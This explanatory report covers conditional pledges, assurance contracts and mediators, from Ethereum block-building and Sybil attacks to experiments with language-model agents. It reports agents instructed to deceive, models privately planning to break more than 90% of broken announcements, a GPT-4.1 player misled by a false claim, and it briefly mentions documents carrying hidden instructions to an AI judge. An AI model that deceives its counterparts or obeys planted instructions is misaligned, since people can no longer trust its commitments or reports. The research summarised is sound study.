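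More than 88% of Ethereum's blocks already come through software that connects validators with specialist builders, according to CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade*. The planned upgrade would make this division of labour part of Ethereum itself, so validators would no longer depend on outside intermediaries, but builders could still profit from choosing the order of transactions.

A separate proposal would make it harder for builders to leave out valid transactions, which would help protect a pledge sent just before a deadline. In November, The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that developers were debating whether to drop this proposal from the upgrade after Glamsterdam. They had not set a date for Glamsterdam to reach the main network.

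### Mediators for AI agents

Sun and colleagues argue that AI agents would face the same problem, because much of the research on cooperation between them assumes a trustworthy mediator. A mediator that can repeatedly run copies of an agent could find out exactly what the agent would accept. Even one that sees only bids has an advantage. Suppose the highest bidder in an auction offers 100 but pays only the second-highest bid, 60. An auctioneer who sees both bids can add a fake one of 99 and collect an extra 39.

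Sun and colleagues also expect agents to compete to commit first, for example by flooding a network so that rivals' commitments don't reach the mediator. They base this on an analogy with blockchain trading rather than on tests of AI agents.

Hiding an agent's messages may not protect it if its behaviour is predictable. On Base, a trading script bought a new token about every two minutes, and a bot sandwiched it more than 200 times. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the bot didn't need to see pending orders because it could predict the next one from the pattern.

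### Fake accounts and self-funded campaigns

Suppose a donor promises to add 500 to a campaign once 50 people have given. Only 20 people give, so the organiser opens 30 accounts and donates 1 from each. He gets his 30 back along with the donor's 500. This is a Sybil attack, which people have also used against quadratic funding.

Fake accounts don't help if the condition depends on the total amount given. If the donor had promised 500 once others had given 500 in total, 30 donations of 1 would count the same as one donation of 30. Fake accounts also don't help anyone collect more in refund bonuses if the bonus is a percentage of each pledge. If a campaign pays a fixed bonus to the first five people who pledge 50, one person with 250 and five accounts can collect all five bonuses, whereas a bonus of 20% of each pledge would pay her the same amount however she divided her money.

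But an organiser can also exploit a condition that counts money, by topping up the campaign himself. If the public has given 300, he can add 200, either his own or borrowed for a day, to trigger the donor's 500. The contract then pays him 1,000, which leaves him with 800 after he takes back or repays the 200.

An organiser can also top up an assurance contract and get his own money straight back, as in the earlier Bitcoin example. If villagers have pledged 60 towards a road that costs 90, he can add 30, build nothing and keep the 60 that the contract should have refunded. Paying the builder directly would help, unless the builder is working with him.

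Identity checks make it harder to create fake participants, but they reduce privacy and exclude people without the right documents. Sun and colleagues consider such checks impractical for software agents, which are more prone to Sybil attacks than people are. An alternative is to require a deposit from each participant. With the $500 deposit in the New Hampshire example, someone who added 1,000 fake signers would have risked $500,000, but the deposit would also have deterred some real signers.

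### Cartels and lopsided bargains

The same kind of conditional pledge that helps villagers build a road can help buyers conspire against a seller. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how this could work when several identical items are for sale and winners pay what they bid. Suppose two items are on sale to three buyers, who value an item at 10, 8 and 6 and know each other's values. Normally the first two buyers each bid just over 6 and win.

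With contracts, the first buyer can commit to bidding almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and to bidding normally if either refuses. He then gets one item nearly free, and the others have an equal chance of getting the second.

| | Gain in an ordinary auction | Average gain with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who values an item at 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Buyer who values an item at 8 | 2 | 4 |
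| Buyer who values an item at 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Seller's revenue | 12 | 0 |

All three buyers gain, so none has a reason to refuse. A minimum price would limit the seller's loss. The scheme can fail when some buyers value the items far more than others do, because those buyers would rather pay than risk losing a lottery. The first buyer can win over a few of them by promising them an item too.

Sellers could do the same to buyers. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, consider a trader who needs one of several upcoming block producers to process a trade. Suppose the trade is worth 100 to her and loses 10% of its value with each block she waits. The first producer can normally charge only 10, because the next might process it for nothing. With a contract, he can threaten to undercut any later producer who refuses to commit to an even higher price,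 which lets him charge nearly 100. Landis and Schwartzbach don't think this is feasible today, partly because most blockchains limit what contracts can do.

Ordinary cartels have trouble stopping members from secretly cutting prices, because courts won't enforce the agreement. A smart contract that held members' deposits could enforce it without a court, at least for prices the contract could read.

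A contract can also be unfair to the people who sign it. Anna's contract gets the streetlight built, but she takes 19 of the 20 units of gain. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which a software agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the benefit of cooperating. People sometimes refuse such offers even when refusing loses them money, as some participants in the Auckland experiment did when they vetoed stingy pledges. A program that only maximised its owner's money would accept Anna's contract, because 1 unit is more than nothing.

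### Sealed commitments and restricted conditions

Sealing everyone's commitments until all of them are in would stop players from reading one another's pledges before making their own. Each player could publish a digital fingerprint of her commitment, then reveal the commitment itself once every fingerprint was in. This adds a step, and a player who dislikes what the others have revealed might refuse to reveal hers, so the contract would need to require a deposit that she would lose by refusing.

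Sealing also fails if players can make other commitments before the sealed round. Anna could publish a separate contract under which she loses 20 if her sealed pledge is above 41. Paying 50 would then leave her worse off than having no light, so Ben would again have to choose between paying 59 and going without.

A platform could instead restrict what commitments may depend on. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's reaction functions depend only on other players' actions, so a seller couldn't use one to demand that a buyer deploy a particular contract. But the restriction would also stop players from reserving their cooperation for people who had adopted a reciprocal rule. And on an open blockchain, anyone can avoid the restriction by writing a contract outside the platform that reads other contracts.

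Anna's offer would pass even stricter rules. Under it, she never pays less when Ben pays more, and he is better off accepting it than refusing. To rule it out, the platform would have to decide how the neighbours should share the cost, without knowing what the light is worth to each of them.

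## What happens when AI agents are given contracts and conditional commitments?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions for somebody, such as buying goods or negotiating a price. Most current agents run on large language models, which produce text and computer code. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of these models play a board game in which they could write binding contracts with each other.

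### Contracts between two agents

Each player has to cross a board of red and blue squares, using one chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who gets across scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and one who doesn't scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards, each player needs two chips from the other to finish. If each supplies the chips for two of the other's squares and both take the shortest routes, both end with 70 points.

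In the main version of the game, players can't swap chips on the spot, so they promise to pay for each other's later moves. Either player can refuse to pay when the time comes. Refusing saves 5 points, and a player who no longer needs the other's help loses nothing by it.

Wyse and colleagues added three kinds of contract. Under a chip contract, the players agree which squares each will supply chips for, and a program transfers the chips. Under a natural-language contract, the players make the same kind of agreement, but another language model rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and judges whether the agreement covers the move. Under a points contract, a program transfers up to 20 points from a player who reaches the goal to the other player. All three contracts depend on the players' actions, not on their code, and each involves only two players.

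Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself. Their instructions were to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

| Contract | Share of the highest possible joint score | Games in which both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Chips, enforced by a program | 89% | 79% |
| Chips, interpreted by a judge | 75% | 57% |
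| Points, enforced by a program | 78% | 62% |

The chip contract probably helped mainly by preventing broken promises. In another version of the game, where players could swap chips immediately and so had less need to trust each other, the same contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%.

The natural-language contract did worst on the boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the program-enforced one. The judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, although that count doesn't include moves it wrongly refused. The larger problem seems to have been that players relied too much on the contract. It covered about 1.3 of the two squares each player needed, but they made half as many extra deals as players with a program-enforced contract.

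Wyse and colleagues also paired different models on these boards. The table adds up the two players' average scores, out of a possible 140.

| First player and second player | No contract | Program-enforced chip contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 130 | 120 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 134 | 120 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 8 | 101 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 55 | 114 |

Without a contract, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, while Qwen, a smaller model from Alibaba, kept 6 of 133. The contract was very valuable with a partner who defaulted and slightly harmful with one who didn't. (Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.)

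On another 40 boards, one player could finish alone and the other couldn't. The chip contract raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A program can enforce an agreement, but the agents still have to find one that benefits them both. Both players did better than they could have done alone in only 6% of these games with the contract, and in none without one.

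Contracts between AI agents predate language models. In work by Haupt and colleagues (2024), and in its extension to the video game Minecraft by Yocum and colleagues (2023), agents learned by trial and error from rewards, and contracts changed those rewards. Wyse and colleagues describe these contracts as having a fixed form in which the agents bargained over only one number. Language models can instead propose the terms themselves.

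### Programs that read programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) came closer to program equilibrium. Two players submitted programs, and each program received the other's code before choosing its moves.

The researchers first tested whether language models could understand such code. The models read 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

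This test doesn't distinguish a program that always cooperates from one that retaliates. Both cooperate with a constant cooperator, so the right answer is "yes" for both. A player deciding whether to free-ride would need to know which one she was facing.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players. The programs played a ten-round game, after which the model could study the opponent's code and write a new program. This cycle was repeated ten times. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

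The researchers then used the scores to calculate which type would spread if successful types multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players could collect coins at each other's expense, agents that maximised their score displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive agents.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's previous move. Their programs could have responded to the opponent's code, but they mostly responded to its actions. That works when players meet repeatedly, but the experiment doesn't test Tennenholtz's original case, a single-round dilemma in which there is no previous move to copy.

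In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had two agents respond to each other's code, but in games where both always want the same outcome. In one game, both players earn 11 if they choose the best pair of actions, but each loses 30 if only one of them switches to the second option. The agents quickly found the best pair. Their results were less consistent in a game where they had to move around a grid and lift food together.

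These games don't test whether commitments prevent defection, because neither player could gain by defecting. A language model read one player's code while writing the other's, but the finished programs didn't read each other's code or otherwise check whom they were playing.

Lin and colleagues explain that agents would exchange code instead of the neural networks behind their decisions because a short program is much easier to inspect. A network may contain billions of numbers, and two networks that behave alike can contain very different ones.

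### Groups of agents

*CoopEval* (2026) compares contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation as ways to sustain cooperation between language models. Each agent proposes a contract or mediator, and the agents choose one by approval voting, each voting for as many proposals as it likes. Contracts and mediators worked best across four social dilemmas. The contracts let players share what they gain when another player gives something up to cooperate, much like the payments Andreoni and Varian studied. Contracts depend on what players do, whereas a mediator depends on which players have delegated to it. The voting procedure can handle more than two agents, but that alone doesn't show how well contracts work in large groups.

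Findings from public goods games with people may not apply to AI agents. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven language models contributed more at the end of a repeated game than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. In the same game, contributions from a simulated group of conditional cooperators fell from 48% of their money to 7%, and contributions in human groups also tend to fall. The models made no binding pledges in this game.

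If contributions don't fall, a pledge is less necessary. But whether they fall may depend on the model. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models in a group dilemma, cites *Corrupted by Reasoning*, which, according to its title, found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

Researchers have also tested groups of agents on projects that have a funding threshold but no conditional pledges. In a game from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents can each contribute up to 20 tokens per round to a shared project. The project pays nothing until contributions total 800 tokens, which takes at least four rounds, and then pays each agent 40 tokens in every remaining round. The agents don't know the threshold and can't communicate or get a refund, so early contributors risk losing their tokens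 if the group falls short, a risk that an assurance contract would remove.

No published experiment seems to have given a large group of language models binding pledges with a refund or a refund bonus. Group size should not prevent such a test, since *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) already includes a threshold game.

Such a test would be useful because models often don't keep promises that nobody enforces. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three leading models played six games in which they made a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Announcements were not binding and did not depend on what others announced. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had privately planned to break more than 90% of the announcements they broke.

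The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break almost all of them in another. Some models treated an announcement as a commitment, while others treated it as empty talk. The resulting gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, so the more trusting models did not catch up as they gained experience.

### Infrastructure for agents' commitments

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose building shared systems outside the agents to govern how they interact, as traffic lights do for drivers. These would include ways to make commitments binding. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents with money to spend could use assurance contracts to fund shared projects or start companies.

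They also imagine that agents developing AI could promise not to build systems above a certain capability without enough safeguards, as long as others do the same. This would be a conditional version of the promises that AI companies have so far mostly made separately.

Smart contracts could already carry out many of these agreements without changes for agents. But an agent might misunderstand its user and pledge money to a project she doesn't support. Chan and colleagues suggest building tools to undo an agent's mistakes. These would protect the user but make her agent's pledges less credible, because other contributors would know she might cancel. One compromise would be to allow cancellation only until the campaign closes, as Kickstarter does. Chan and colleagues offer these ideas as directions for research and don't test them.

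Schlegel and Sun suggest other uses for the secure hardware that could make a mediator forget the pledges it has read. When an agent tries to sell information, the buyer wants to see it before paying, but has no reason to pay once he has seen it. The seller can safely show the information if the buyer's agent inspects it inside secure hardware that deletes it unless the buyer pays.

Forgetting can also help a seller keep a promise about prices. Suppose a shop sells the same product to one customer on two days, and knows only that he would pay somewhere between 0 and 1 each day. If the shop remembers that he bought on the first day, it will raise the price on the second. He expects this, so he is less willing to buy on the first day. In Schlegel and Sun's example, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't, and earns an average of 0.45 over the two days.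 If the customer knows the shop will forget him overnight, it charges 0.5 both days and earns an average of 0.5 in total.

Sometimes forgetting works only if a whole group does it. In another of their examples, a gang kills shopkeepers who offer it too little, to frighten the next ones. If all the shopkeepers visibly forget what the gang has done, it can't build a reputation, so a rational gang accepts small payments. A shopkeeper who forgets alone is still in danger, because the gang wants to frighten the others.

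These results are theoretical. Forgetting could also undermine cooperation, since an agent that plays tit-for-tat has to remember what its opponent did last time.

### Obstacles that agents might escape

People in public goods experiments sometimes misunderstand the payoffs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models can interpret many programs correctly, but models also make mistakes when negotiating. In one of Wyse and colleagues' transcripts, a GPT-4.1 player offered a red chip for a blue square. The other player then claimed that it could finish without help, although neither player could do so on that board. The first player accepted the claim and agreed to pay for an extra square. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such errors.

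Agents may also negotiate faster than people. The models in the board game agreed on a contract within the eight-turn limit 86% of the time, but the experiment had only two players and no comparison with human negotiators.

AI agents' speed could make a unanimity rule more practical. If each of 50 members has a 93% chance of accepting a contract, the group will need about 38 attempts on average to reach agreement. People would probably give up, but agents might get through that many in an afternoon. But this assumes that each attempt is independent, and an agent with a good reason to refuse will probably refuse every time. Nobody seems to have tested this with a large group.

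An agent could also submit a short program to act for it, which would reveal how it will act but not how it reached that decision. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment shows that language models can write and respond to such programs. Revealing the agent's circumstances is riskier. When one GPT-4.1 player could finish alone and the other needed help, the stronger player negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both could see each other's position, and 5.1 when neither could. Hardware that erased the information afterwards would not have protected the weaker player, because the stronger player used the information during the negotiation.

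### Obstacles that remain or grow

Agents make Sybil attacks easier, because one owner can start more copies. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to a person or company, possibly through an intermediary that keeps the identity private. A contract could then count owners instead of agents. An owner could still recruit other people to register agents for him, and the proposal does not include a test of how well it would work.

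Program equilibrium also requires proof that the program a player shows is the one that will act. A blockchain provides this proof for a smart contract. For other programs, the same secure hardware can issue a certificate that identifies the code or model it is running. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which protecting a language model this way slowed it by no more than 7%. This technology has known security flaws, and the experiments with agents described here did not use it.

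Knowing which model is running isn't enough to predict what it will do. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, Kimi K2 behaved cooperatively or deceptively depending on its instructions, so the certificate would have to cover the instructions too. Even then, an owner could run a cooperative agent on the certified machine and use another computer to break the agreement. Chan and colleagues point out that an owner might also switch the agent off before it kept its promise.

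Contracts that depend on outside facts, such as a building's appearance in Chan and colleagues' example, would still need an oracle. A language model might be able to judge photographs or inspection reports that an ordinary smart contract couldn't use. But the judge in the board game had a complete and accurate record of every move. A judge deciding whether a road was finished would have to deal with missing or forged evidence, and perhaps with documents containing hidden instructions to approve the payment.

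Better cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the agreement, like the seller facing the buyers' cartel described earlier. Chan and colleagues warn that people less able to use these technologies could lose out.

The two-player experiments can't measure this harm, because nobody is outside the agreement. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest adding more players to see whether two agents would join forces against a third.
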